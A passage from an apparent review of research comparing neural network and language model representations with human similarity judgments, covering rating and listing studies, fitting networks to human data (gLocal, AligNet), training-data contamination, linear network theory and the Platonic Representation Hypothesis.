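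The researchers checked whether a model's ratings agreed with an individual person's as closely as two people's ratings agreed with each other. They found no evidence that the model did worse in 16 of 28 comparisons for general dimensions, which covered four models and seven dimensions. The same was true of only 4 of 24 comparisons for the senses and 2 of 20 for movement, all six with GPT-4. An earlier version of the work, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), reports that GPT-4's correlation with average human ratings was above 0.90 for pleasantness but 0.58 for how much a word involves the feet and legs. The published version also includes an RSA, but its matrices come from the ratings, so all of these results concern the models' answers rather than their activations.

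The weak match for the senses is compatible with GPT-4's 0.92 for pitch because the two studies asked different questions. Marjieh and colleagues asked how two tones compare, whereas Xu, Peng and colleagues asked how much people experience a flower, for example, by smelling it. Texts about music describe how tones are related, but texts rarely describe how much the torso is involved in experiencing a flower.

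The two groups disagree about what GPT-4 gained from training on images. Xu, Peng and colleagues found that models with visual training matched people better on vision-related dimensions. Marjieh and colleagues found that GPT-4 improved on the older models by about as much for pitch as for colour, which they attribute to richer training on text. Neither comparison isolates the effect of images, because GPT-4 differs from its predecessors in many other ways.

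Newer models have narrowed some of the gaps in ratings. Hong, Shao and Feng (2026), in *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations*, had 20 people and five models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, rate 766 Chinese words on ten dimensions. The larger models agreed better with people on eight of the ten, including perception and movement, but agreement did not reliably improve for emotion or animacy. OpenAI hasn't published the models' sizes, so the size ranking relies on outside estimates. The ratings also come, again, from the models' answers rather than their activations.

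### Rating given properties and listing them freely

All of these rating tasks specify which property the model should consider. In *The Grounding Gap* (2026), Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou also tested what models mention when no property is specified. They asked 21 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for four properties, situations or associations for each of 293 abstract nouns, such as "justice". Another model sorted the responses into four types: sensory and motor, emotional and internal, social, and verbal association.

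Each model went through the list ten times, which gives 40 responses per word. If 12 of the 40 responses for "justice" concern emotions, the word's emotional share is 0.3. For each of the four types, the researchers correlated these shares with people's across all the words, then averaged the correlations. They also ran a second listing experiment with different words and types, and a rating experiment in which the models scored nouns on dimensions such as taste, emotion and morality.

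| Task | Best model's correlation with people | Human ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Rating 751 nouns on 14 dimensions | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| Listing properties of 293 abstract nouns | 0.38 | 0.97 |
| Listing properties of 235 abstract words | 0.37 | 0.92 |

On the 93 words in both the rating task and the first listing task, models reached 78.4 percent of the human ceiling when rating but 31.8 percent when listing. Larger models were better at rating but not reliably better at listing. The models named far more verbal associations than people did, and far fewer emotions and internal states.

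Chlapanis and colleagues tested several more ordinary explanations for the gap. When two of the researchers sorted three models' responses by hand, the average correlation rose by only about 0.01. Changing the wording of the prompt or the number of properties didn't close the gap either. Models without the later training on conversation came moderately closer to people. That training therefore seems to contribute to the gap, consistent with Ku and colleagues' warning, but it doesn't account for all of it.

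The listing score measures which types of property a model mentions, so a model can score badly even when every property it lists is true. For example, it might list "law" and "court" for "justice", where people more often mention anger or relief. Like feature norms, the lists depend on what seems worth mentioning, and the models differ most from people in this respect. But models don't always do better at rating. Suresh and colleagues found that GPT-3's feature lists matched people's better than its ratings did, though they used concrete things and completed the lists with yes-or-no questions.

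Chlapanis and colleagues also analyzed the activations of two Gemma 3 models using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks an activation vector down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They recorded how strong each feature was just before the model began to list a word's properties, and compared this with human ratings of the same word. For most dimensions, the best feature correlated with the human ratings at 0.6 to 0.8. For some dimensions, it matched the human ratings better than the ratings the model gave when asked.

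This model's answers don't match its activations and show less than the activations contain. Chlapanis and colleagues also held some of these features at a high level and found that the model then listed more properties of the corresponding type, especially social ones. The features can therefore influence the lists, though a feature may have effects at an artificially high strength that it doesn't have at its normal strength. The researchers treat this part as exploratory.

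The comparison between features and ratings also favours the features. For each dimension, the researchers searched many features for the one that best matched the human ratings, whereas the model gave only one set of ratings. Some feature would probably match fairly well by chance. Choosing the feature on half of the words and scoring it on the other half would show how much of its advantage is real.

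## Fitting a network to human judgments

The distances between a network's activation vectors depend on the features that matter to people and on many others. Researchers can reweight these features until the network's similarities agree with people's. Interpreting the improved match is harder, because the researchers used human judgments to produce it.

### Giving each feature a weight

In the simplest version, every feature gets one weight. If f_ik is the value of feature k for item i, and w_k is the weight of that feature, the modelled similarity of items i and j is

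s_ij = Σ_k w_k f_ik f_jk.

When all weights are 1, the weighted dot product is the same as the ordinary dot product. The linear transform in the 2022 comparison of image networks can also mix features, so it has far more parameters.

In an invented example, a network has two features, one for how much blue a picture contains and one for signs of a mammal. A picture of a dolphin scores 3 and 2, a shark 3 and 1, and a cow 1 and 3. Biologically minded participants then rate how similar each pair is from 0 to 10.

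| Pair | Product for blue | Product for mammal | Raw similarity | People's rating | Fitted | Fitted with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphin, cow | 3 | 6 | 9 | 7 | 7 | 5.9 |
| Dolphin, shark | 9 | 2 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 5.1 |
| Shark, cow | 3 | 3 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 3.5 |

In the raw similarities, the dolphin is closest to the shark, mostly because both pictures are blue. Weights of ⅓ for blue and 1 for mammal reproduce all three ratings exactly. For dolphin and cow, the weighted sum is ⅓ × 3 + 1 × 6 = 7.

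The last column comes from ridge regression, which minimises the squared errors plus a penalty of λ times the sum of the squared weights. With λ at 10, the weights become 0.39 and 0.79. The fit is worse, but the pairs are still in the right order. The penalty is useful because real networks have thousands of features. With even three features for the three pairs, some set of weights would reproduce almost any ratings, including careless ones. Researchers choose λ by testing several values on data left out of the fitting.

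### New pairs, new photographs, new subjects

In *Evaluating (and improving) the correspondence between deep neural networks and human representations*, Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths (2017) applied this method to six sets of 120 photographs. Each set has 7,140 pairs, and ten people rated the similarity of each pair from 0 to 10. Of the networks they tried, VGG matched the ratings best. The table gives the share of variance in the ratings that VGG's last hidden layer explained, and the reliability of the human ratings.

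| Set | Human reliability | Raw | Fitted, new photographs | Fitted, new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Automobiles | 0.83 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| Mixed objects | 0.70 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| Furniture | 0.65 | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.67 |
| Fruits | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.53 |
| Vegetables | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.52 |

For the "new pairs" column, the researchers left out a sixth of the pairs at a time and predicted them from the rest. Each photograph belongs to 119 pairs, so about 99 were still available for fitting. If people found one armchair unlike all the other furniture, fitting the weights to those 99 pairs could capture that and improve the predictions for the remaining 20. For the "new photographs" column, no photograph appeared in both the fitting and the test. About three-fifths of the improvement for animals remained under this stricter test,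 but only a third of it for furniture and a quarter for automobiles. Some of the drop may come from having less data, because pairs that join a photograph used for fitting to one used for testing have to be discarded.

Weights fitted to one set of images did badly on the others. The animal weights explained 2 percent of the variance for furniture, where the raw features explained 19 percent, and none of the 30 combinations beat the raw features. Peterson and colleagues expected this, since each set informs only a few of the weights. Pictures of fruit contain no legs, for example, so they can't show how much legs matter.

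They then fitted weights to five sets at once and report that these predicted the sixth well, explaining between 53 and 63 percent of the variance. These figures look odd. For fruits, weights fitted to the other five sets supposedly explain 63 percent, more than the 53 percent from weights fitted to fruits. Animals, the easiest set everywhere else, come last with 53 percent, below their raw score. The six figures run in the opposite order to the "new pairs" column, as they would if they were scores on the five sets used for fitting, because leaving out an easy set lowers the average of the rest.

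Later work gives clearer evidence on whether broad training helps. In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) fitted a linear transform to the THINGS judgments, which cover all kinds of objects, and tested it on the same six sets. For the network DINOv2, the rank correlation with people rose from 0.48 to 0.65 on the mixed set, but went from 0.46 to 0.45 on average over the other five. The broad judgments taught the network which broad groups belong together, but not how people compare objects within a group, such as two chairs.

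The furniture ratings are almost perfectly predictable when the test uses new pairs, moderately predictable when it uses new photographs, and not predictable at all when it uses weights from another subject. A fitted score therefore means little unless we know which test the researchers used.

Peterson and colleagues also tested their weights on a different task. They collected 120 new photographs for each set and had a computer sort them into two, three or four groups, using either the raw or the fitted similarities. Then 2,880 people tried to learn the groups by guessing, with feedback after each guess. They were more accurate on the groups from the fitted similarities. This is good evidence that the weights had captured something general about how people sort things, since the fitting had used neither these photographs nor this task. With older, hand-designed image features in place of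 a network's, however, fitting made the groups harder to learn.

### Keeping neighbours together

Most THINGS triplets contain three unrelated objects. A network can learn from them that dogs are more like cats than like teapots, but almost nothing about which two terriers look most alike. A transform fitted only to these triplets can therefore distort the similarities among terriers without increasing its training loss.

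Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues (2023), in *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments*, measured how the transform harmed a version of CLIP. As in the 2022 comparison, the transform raised CLIP's agreement with human choices in THINGS to about 60 percent. But only 12 percent of the test photographs kept the same nearest neighbour, and CLIP's accuracy on new categories, learned from five examples each, fell from 67.7 to 47.6 percent.

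Their solution, gLocal, adds a second goal to the fitting. For each photograph in ImageNet, it turns the similarities to all other photographs into probabilities, so that close neighbours get high values. It penalises the transform for changing these probabilities. A single setting controls how much weight this goal gets relative to agreement with people. With gLocal, 76 percent of photographs kept their nearest neighbour, and the match with people stayed at 60 percent. Accuracy from five examples rose to 69.9 percent.

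After fitting, the two transforms match human similarity judgments almost equally well, but they differ by 22 points on learning new categories, which the match alone would not have shown.

### AligNet: retraining whole networks

A linear transform leaves the network itself unchanged. Retraining the network on the THINGS triplets would go further, but 1,854 photographs are too few. When Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues tried it, accuracy at learning ImageNet categories from one example nearly always fell below where it had started. They therefore developed AligNet, which *Nature* published in 2025, to produce more training data:

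1. They fitted a linear transform to a large image network, SigLIP-So400m, which they call the teacher. They fitted it to the choice probabilities that VICE predicts for each triplet, so the teacher also learned where people are likely to disagree. Its match with THINGS choices rose from 44.2 to 61.7 percent.
2. They ran 1.28 million ImageNet photographs through the teacher, grouped them into clusters, and made ten million triplets with two photographs from one cluster and one from another. The teacher supplied the probability that each pair is the most alike. No person judged any of these triplets.
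3. They retrained seven other networks, the students, to reproduce the teacher's probabilities, with a penalty for moving far from their original weights.

The researchers tested the students on Levels, a new dataset of odd-one-out judgments they collected from 473 people. Coarse triplets show three different kinds of things, fine triplets show three examples of one kind, and class-boundary triplets show two examples of one kind and one of another. The scores are percentages.

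| Triplets | Students before | Students after | Human agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 35.5–57.4 | 65.7–68.6 | 61.9 |
| Fine | 40.8–62.9 | 58.9–62.9 | 65.9 |
| Class boundary | 70.4–93.7 | 93.1–94.2 | 89.2 |

On coarse and class-boundary triplets, the retrained networks score higher than people do. This is possible because the scores are calculated differently. Five people judged each triplet. A network is scored against the majority of all five, and each person against the majority of the other four. Suppose four people reject the teapot and one rejects the dog. A network that rejects the teapot scores 100 percent, but human agreement is 80 percent because the fifth person doesn't match the others. The human score is therefore not a ceiling for the network. A network that exceeds it predicts the group's choice better than a typical member does, which is unsurprising after training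 on averaged judgments.

The student networks also became less certain on the triplets that took people longer. For coarse triplets, the correlation between the networks' uncertainty and human response times rose from between −0.01 and 0.18 before retraining to about 0.5 afterwards. The networks were not trained on response times, so this result is more informative than another odd-one-out score would be.

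### What was there before the fitting

A high match after fitting might be taken to show that the network already had the information needed to judge as people do, that it already used this information, or that it now has a human similarity structure. Each conclusion needs its own evidence. The table gives scores on the coarse Levels triplets for three of the students, with two controls from the same study. In one, the researchers fitted only a linear transform to the THINGS judgments. In the other, they retrained the student to copy the teacher as it was before it was fitted to people.

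| Network | As trained | Linear transform only | Copy of unfitted teacher | AligNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP ViT-B | 46.9 | 68.2 | 51.7 | 68.5 |
| DINOv2 ViT-B | 57.4 | 66.1 | 49.4 | 68.6 |
| ViT-L, trained on ImageNet labels | 35.5 | 41.8 | 57.8 | 68.6 |

For SigLIP, the linear transform alone does nearly as well as AligNet, so SigLIP's activations, like CLIP's, must already have contained the necessary information. After AligNet, ViT-L gets the same score as DINOv2, but a linear transform alone barely helps it. AligNet changed ViT-L's internal weights and may have given it features it didn't have before. A network with random weights matched THINGS choices almost as well after AligNet as the pretrained students did, so a high score after AligNet is not evidence of what a network contained beforehand.

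None of these results shows that a network already used the information. In the toy example, multiplying the blue feature by ⅓ changes the researcher's calculation but not how the network classifies pictures. Only changing the activations themselves could show whether the network relies on that feature.

The last conclusion, that the network now has a human similarity structure, is better supported for the retrained students, because they predicted the choices of new people. But the researchers trained the students to have this structure, so it would be circular to cite their agreement with human judgments as evidence that networks develop it naturally. The seven students' similarity structures also became much more alike, but this isn't evidence that networks naturally converge, since all seven were trained to match the same teacher.

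Fitting also makes it harder to tell which network was most like people to begin with. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, fitted 20 image networks to 4.5 million THINGS judgments. They then used each fitted network to simulate human choices, with as much disagreement as real ones, fitted all 20 original networks to these simulated choices, and checked which predicted new ones best. This test identified the network that had produced the choices less than 80 percent of the time, even with millions of triplets. It picked some networks too often and others too rarely.

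The comparison did better than guessing, which would be right 5 percent of the time. But it was easier than a real comparison because one candidate was always exactly right, and no image network exactly matches human judgments. *No Universal Winner in Model Selection* (2025) suggests part of the reason for the comparison's errors. In simulated brain data, learning weights for the features often improved the fit of both the correct model and its rival.

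A fitted network may also make the same choices as people for different reasons, as VGG-16 did without fitting. The 2026 paper *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* tries to teach models the reasons too. For each THINGS triplet, the researchers used Mahner and colleagues' removal method to find which of the 66 human dimensions mattered most. A language model wrote a short explanation based on that dimension, and the researchers trained other models to give the explanation before the answer. The smallest model, with four billion weights, improved from 53.4 to 56.8 percent accuracy, against a noise ceiling of 68.7 percent. However, nobody had asked the participants for their reasons. The explanations are a language model's account of what a statistical model implies, so a model's ability to produce them is weak evidence that it shares people's reasons.

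A network can match human similarity judgments closely without being trained on them. In *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026), networks trained only to sort pictures into very broad classes matched the THINGS similarities better than every pretrained network in the comparison.

### Does better performance show a truer picture of the world?

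Networks fitted to human judgments often do better at other tasks, which suggests an argument for the world claim. A network that groups things as they really are should need fewer examples to learn a new category and be harder to fool with unusual pictures. If fitting has these effects, it has presumably brought the network closer to how the world is organised.

AligNet improved accuracy from a single example per category in 32 of 40 combinations of network and dataset. It also raised accuracy by up to 9.5 percentage points on a set of photographs that networks tend to misclassify. Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, had already linked human-like similarities to better learning from few examples in networks not fitted to human judgments.

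Most of AligNet's improvement in learning from one example comes from the teacher's own quality and the method of copying it, rather than from the human judgments. Students that copied the unfitted teacher improved nearly as much as students that copied the teacher fitted to human judgments. The fitting brought a further small gain in 80 of 110 comparisons.

The benchmarks are a bigger problem for the argument, because people chose the labels. One group of tests, BREEDS, takes its broad categories from WordNet. A network might be trained on Dalmatians labelled "dog" and then have to label poodles. If fitting it to human judgments has moved all dogs closer together in its representations, it will do better, whether or not the category is biologically correct. Suppose people thought whales were like fish, and the benchmark labelled them as fish. Fitting a network to those people's judgments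 would raise its score while making its representation of whales less biologically accurate.

The pattern of gains fits this explanation. gLocal raised one CLIP model's accuracy from 65.3 to 71.9 percent on 13 broad WordNet categories, but only from 62.8 to 63.3 percent on textures. The network trained from random weights on AligNet alone did about as well as the pretrained students on two of the four BREEDS tests. But with one example per category on ImageNet, it reached only about 27 percent accuracy, compared with 56 percent for a pretrained SigLIP of the same size. Doing well on BREEDS apparently depends on the broad grouping that AligNet teaches and requires little other knowledge of what things look like.

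Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues also fitted gLocal to deliberately wrong answers, in which the odd one out was an item people had not chosen. This either changed nothing or made performance substantially worse. The result shows that the content of the human judgments matters, but not why, because human judgments would help on human categories even if neither the judgments nor the categories matched the world.

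Some human categories follow real divisions. Bird species don't depend on anyone's sense of similarity, and one of the AligNet tests uses photographs of birds labelled by species. Improvement on that test is better evidence for the argument than improvement on "dog" or "furniture". But the test only requires a network to tell the species apart. A network could do this perfectly while placing falcons closer to hawks, which they resemble, than to parrots, which are their closer relatives.

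Fitting can also make a network worse at recognising real kinds. *Adapting Deep Network Features to Capture Psychological Representations* (Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths, 2016), an early version of their work, used the reweighted VGG features to classify photographs of 19 kinds of animals, and the score fell from 0.94 to 0.89. The method used for this test can set weights to zero, so it probably discarded features that distinguish animals but have little effect on how similar people find them. The models trained on explanations had mixed results. The smallest improved from 48.4 to 51.6 percent on one general test of questions about images but dropped from 83.0 to 81.4 percent on another. Their training also included 228,000 ordinary image tasks, which may account for some of the improvement.

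Comparisons with brain recordings don't rely on category labels. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) compares nine AligNet models with their originals and finds that the average correlation between predicted and actual activity in the inferior temporal cortex rose from 0.35 to 0.40. Chong and colleagues instead started with networks already trained to predict brain scans. Fitting these to similarity judgments made their predictions of brain activity 7 to 9 percent less accurate on average, perhaps because any further change would have disturbed what they had learned. Both studies use the brain as the reference, so a gain supports the human claim but not the world claim.

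*Human-Aligned Image Models Improve Visual Decoding from the Brain* (2025) cites work by Shobhita Sundaram and colleagues, who found that networks fitted to human judgments in the same way as DreamSim got better at counting objects and at finding other pictures of the same object. The correct answers in these tasks don't depend on human categories or brain activity, so the gains can't come from matching human labels. They suggest that human judgments can help a network represent what is in a picture. But a network can count objects correctly without matching human judgments of how similar those objects are.

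## Finding out why networks and people agree

One version of CLIP picks the same odd one out as people 47 percent of the time, where chance is 33 percent, although nobody fitted it to their choices. One possible reason is that CLIP learned from captions that people wrote, so human judgments were in its training data. Another is that people and CLIP learned about the same world. Dogs look and behave more like wolves than like teapots, and any system that learns enough about these things may group them that way.

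Both explanations can be true at once, because when someone labels a photograph "dog", the label is a human judgment and is usually also correct. The difference hardly matters for the human claim, which only requires that the network match people, but it matters a great deal for the world claim and for any report that networks arrived at a human-like organisation on their own. If the training data included human judgments, treating their reappearance in the network as independent confirmation is circular.

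Researchers can help distinguish these explanations by changing the training. If the match comes from human data, it should shrink when they remove labels and text, and the network should reproduce people's mistakes. If it comes from the world, a network trained on plain sensor recordings should still match people, especially where people are right. The design of networks or the scoring method could also produce agreement regardless of training, so untrained networks serve as a control.

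### How human judgments get into the training data

The makers of ImageNet took its categories from WordNet and searched the web for photographs of each. Standard training on these labels treats all wrong answers as equally wrong, so it gives a network no direct information that a terrier is more like a spaniel than a teapot. The labels only determine which pictures belong to the same category. But people also chose how finely to divide the categories, and roughly 120 of the 1,000 in the usual version are breeds of dog. A network trained on them needs many features that distinguish dog breeds and few that distinguish, say, mosses.

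Captions contain more information than labels about which things people judge to be similar. Cats and dogs both appear in sentences about pets, sofas and vets, so learning to match pictures with captions can lead a network to give them similar vectors. Language models learn from text alone, which may include the ratings and feature norms that researchers later use to score them.

### A network that returns the table it was given

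In the simplest case, we can calculate exactly how human data determine a network's similarities. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) studies networks that learn to predict the properties of an item. Each item has its own input unit, so the network gets no information about what an item such as a canary looks like. One weight matrix, W₁, turns the input into a hidden vector, and a second, W₂, turns that vector into predicted properties. The units only add up their weighted inputs, so the whole network is equivalent to the single matrix W₂W₁.

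Here is a table of properties adapted from their example:

| Property | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| grows | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| moves | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| has roots | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| flies | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| swims | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| has bark | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| has petals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Any such table can be written as a product USVᵀ, its singular value decomposition. Each column of V gives every item a position on one axis, the matching column of U says which properties go with that axis, and S holds the strength of each axis. For this table the axes are:

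| Axis | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What all four share | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | √7 ≈ 2.65 |
| Animals against plants | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | √3 ≈ 1.73 |
| Canary against salmon | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Oak against rose | 0 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 | 1 |

Saxe and colleagues solved the equations for a network that starts with small random weights and gradually reduces its squared error. The network learns the axes separately, and the strength of each rises from near zero to its value in S. At the end, W₂W₁ equals USVᵀ, so the network predicts every property correctly. The two layers split the strengths evenly, so W₁ equals R√S Vᵀ for some rotation R.

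The hidden vectors of the items are the columns of W₁, and their dot products are the entries of W₁ᵀW₁. The rotation cancels out, leaving

W₁ᵀW₁ = V√S RᵀR √S Vᵀ = VSVᵀ.

For canary and salmon this gives 2.65 × 0.25 + 1.73 × 0.25 − 1 × 0.5, or 0.59. For canary and oak it gives 0.66 − 0.43, or 0.23. Canary and salmon share two properties in the table, and canary and oak share one, so the network's similarities have the same order as the counts of shared properties. The matrix of counts is VS²Vᵀ, which has the same axes as the network's similarities but with squared strengths. In a less regular table, the squaring can change the order of nearly tied pairs, but not the axes.

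If the people who filled in the table wrongly believed that salmon have roots and never move, the trained network would give salmon a similarity of 0.54 to the oak and 0.23 to the canary. Its similarities would again come in the same order as these people's property counts, so RSA would give a perfect score even though the people and the network were both wrong about salmon.

The network also learns broad distinctions before fine ones, as children generally do. The time it takes to learn an axis of strength *s* is proportional to ln(*s*/ε)/*s*, where ε is the axis's tiny starting strength. With ε at 0.01, separating canary from salmon takes about one and a half times as long as separating animals from plants. Because the table alone can produce this order, finding it in a network is not evidence that the network learns the way humans do.

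The derivation would be the same if biologists had measured the properties with instruments, and the network's similarities would then follow the biology. It shows that a network can reproduce the structure of its training data, whatever their source. Photographs of two terriers are alike before anyone labels them, but Saxe and colleagues assume that the inputs have no such similarities, so the derivation leaves out one way the world could influence a real image network. The derivation also depends on small starting weights. If they are large, R need not be close to a rotation, and a network could predict every property correctly with quite different hidden similarities.

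### The same calculation for text

The word vectors in word2vec have almost the same form as these hidden vectors. Nava and Wyart start from a matrix that records how far each pair of words' co-occurrence exceeds chance. A word's coordinates are its positions on the strongest axes of this matrix, each multiplied by the square root of the axis's strength. The dot product of two word vectors therefore approximately recovers the pair's excess co-occurrence. Nava and Wyart also prove that broad branches separate before finer ones, as they predicted for the organism tree, in any regular tree where the excess is always positive and shrinks with distance. The vectors can therefore reflect that a canary is an animal even if nobody writes it, as long as people mention canaries and animals together.

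Ramidi and Scharp quote the philosopher Anders Søgaard's explanation that words used together tend to refer to things that occur together in our experience. Someone who describes a hike will mention mountains, trails and camping. On this account, the statistics of text come from the world by way of human experience and interests, so they can differ from how often things occur. Writers mention black sheep far more often than the numbers in real flocks would suggest, and a model trained on their text can't check it against the animals themselves.

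Ramidi and Scharp point out that the word for dragon has nearly the same neighbours in English and Portuguese vector spaces, including words for serpents and monsters, and they expect pictures of dragons to follow the same pattern. Since dragons don't exist, this agreement must come from people's stories and drawings. Human data can therefore produce agreement without any influence from the things themselves, though this doesn't show that agreement about dogs has the same source.

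### Published tests and norms

A language model could also match a human reference because it has seen the reference. Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, measured this for four questionnaires about personality, values, morals and antisocial traits. They gave 21 models several tasks:

| Task | Average of 21 models | GPT-5 | Comparison |
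|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduce an item from its number (similarity to the original) | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.32 for a definition of the trait |
| Fill in an item's missing keyword (share correct) | 0.39 | 0.79 | none available |
| Name the trait an item measures (F1) | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.2 by guessing, for five traits |
| Answer so as to get a given score (average error in points) | 0.45 | 0.10 | 1.7 to 2.2 by guessing |

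Han and colleagues conclude that contamination is widespread, but the strongest results are poor evidence for this, because someone who has never seen a personality questionnaire can tell that being talkative relates to extraversion and work out which answer would give a high score. Reproducing an item from its number does require memory, and on that task the average model does no better than a definition of the trait would. GPT-5 clearly does better, and it also fills in four-fifths of the keywords. The safest conclusion is that some recent models have memorised a good deal of some questionnaires.

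Similarity ratings and feature norms may appear less often in training data than personality questionnaires, which people constantly reprint and discuss. The ratings for 435 pairs of tools and reptiles, for example, may exist only in one data file. Models are more likely to have memorised SimLex-999, because language researchers have used it as a standard test for years. Memorisation is also more likely to affect the ratings a model gives when asked than the distances between its activation vectors, because a model can repeat a rating even if the distance between the two words' vectors doesn't match it.

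For most models, nobody outside the company can check whether the training text contains the norms. Conde, Grandury and colleagues (2025), in *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox*, warn that this applies even to models with public weights, such as LLaMA, if the training data are secret. Researchers can search the training text of fully open models such as OLMo 2, but Conde and colleagues find that these models don't yet perform as well. The practical alternative is to test models on new ratings, as Marjieh and colleagues did for pitch and consonants.

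Using language models instead of people to produce norms creates a further risk of circularity. Conde and colleagues explain how to do this. In their example, a model's estimates of English word familiarity correlated at 0.8 with human ratings, and at 0.9 after they trained it on some of those ratings. They insist on checking such norms against human data. If researchers skip that check and later use the norms as a human reference, they will be scoring one model against another.

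### Captions that predict judgments about pictures

In *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception*, Bavaresco, Klarić and colleagues (2026) examined how much of people's similarity structure for pictures is available in words. They used the judgments of eight people who had each arranged 100 photographs by similarity. Five image-processing models each wrote a set of captions for the photographs, and crowd workers had already written a sixth set. Five language models trained only on text then turned each caption into a vector. For comparison, the researchers took vectors directly from two kinds of image network, each in versions trained without labels, with ImageNet labels and with captions.

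Some of the caption vectors matched people's arrangements better than any set of image vectors did. The best results came from fairly long captions, about 30 words on average, and from language models with extra training in representing the meaning of whole texts. One combination of captions and model came close to the lower estimate of the noise ceiling. The crowd workers' captions, which average 11 words, generally did worse.

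A caption includes little beyond what its writer thought worth mentioning about a picture. If captions predict people's arrangements so well, people must have arranged the pictures largely by what is easy to put into words, such as what is in the scene and what is happening. They may even have named the contents to themselves while sorting. The result fits Kriegeskorte and Kievit's observation that judgments separate categories more sharply than activity in visual cortex does. When Bavaresco and colleagues predicted activity in visual areas of the brain, the caption vectors did slightly worse than the image vectors.

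This makes the caption route plausible for networks like CLIP, because captions evidently contain a lot of what such a network would need to match people. It doesn't show that CLIP's match comes from the captions, though. Captions also describe what is in the photographs, so the world could still be the common source. The comparison could also favour deeper models, which have more layers to choose from. The researchers used whichever layer matched each participant best, and taking the best of many layers raises a score even when none of them matches well.

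### Did evolution fit human similarity to the world?

The argument that networks and people agree because they share a common world starts with people. In *Natural Kinds* (1969), the philosopher W. V. Quine asked why our expectations about nature turn out right as often as they do. If a berry makes us ill, we avoid berries that look like it, which helps only if berries that look alike to us tend to have similar effects. Quine's answer was natural selection. Creatures whose sense of similarity led them to bad predictions tended to die before reproducing, so the survivors' sense of similarity fits the world reasonably well.

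In *Perceptual-cognitive universals as reflections of the world*, Shepard (2001) turned this idea into a mathematical theory. Suppose an animal learns that one plant is poisonous. Other plants of the same kind are poisonous too, but the animal doesn't know how far the kind extends. If the possible plants are arranged along a line, the poisonous kind covers a stretch of length *s* somewhere around the first plant. A second plant at distance *d* from the first falls inside this stretch with probability 1 − *d*/*s*, or zero if *d* is larger than *s*. If *s* is 4, a plant at distance 1 has a 75 percent chance of being poisonous, and a plant at distance 2 has a 50 percent chance.

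Since the animal doesn't know *s*, it has to average over the possible lengths. If it gives length *s* the weight μ²*s*e^(−μ*s*), the average is exactly e^(−μ*d*), so its expectation of poison falls off exponentially with distance. Shepard showed that other reasonable weights give nearly the same curve. The curve fits colour data well, both from people judging similarity and from pigeons that were trained to respond to one colour and then shown others. The pigeons hadn't learned from human labels, so the result is good evidence that at least this feature of similarity doesn't depend on culture.

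Quine and Shepard give us a reason to expect a high value for *b*, the correlation between people and the world in the formula that limits what a match with people can show. But it matters which relations in the world evolution fitted us to, as Shepard's treatment of colour illustrates. People see red and violet as alike, although their wavelengths are at opposite ends of the visible spectrum. The way natural surfaces reflect light varies in five to eight independent ways, while human colour vision has only three dimensions. Shepard suggests that three is the number needed to correct for changes in daylight, so that a leaf looks the same colour at noon and at sunset. If he is right, colour similarity is well adapted because it ignores much of what is physically there.

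Quine drew a similar limit. He wrote that, by our untutored standards, a marsupial mouse is more like an ordinary mouse than like a kangaroo, but in zoology it is closer to the kangaroo. Evolution gave us standards of similarity that help with food, predators and tools, and science had to replace some of them. So the evolutionary argument supports the world claim for relations that affected our ancestors' survival, but gives much less support for relations such as common descent, which rarely did.

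### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola (2024) made the corresponding argument for networks in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They proposed that networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on the same statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's prisoners, who see only shadows on a cave wall. In this analogy, pictures and sentences are the shadows, and the networks are supposed to recover the reality behind them.

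Their argument, as Ramidi and Scharp set it out, treats the world as a series of events. Each picture or sentence is an observation of an event, and no two events produce the same observation. We therefore get the same count of how often two events occur together from their pictures as from their descriptions. Many training methods push the dot product of two vectors towards the logarithm of how far the pair's co-occurrence exceeds chance. Nava and Wyart measured nearly the same quantity in text. With enough data and capacity, an image network and a language model would then have the same dot products, so their vectors would differ only by a rotation.

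Huh and colleagues gave further reasons to expect convergence from larger models. Few representations are good for many tasks at once, large networks are more likely to find them, and training favours simple solutions. The weak point is the assumption that different events produce different observations. A photograph doesn't show the far side of a house, and a caption usually leaves out the weather, so different events often produce the same observation. Ramidi and Scharp object that much writing isn't an observation of anything. They accept that models share a structure, but think it reflects the world as humans experience it, and not necessarily reality at its most fundamental. Whether convergence could settle what a network's states are about is a separate question.

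### Measuring the convergence

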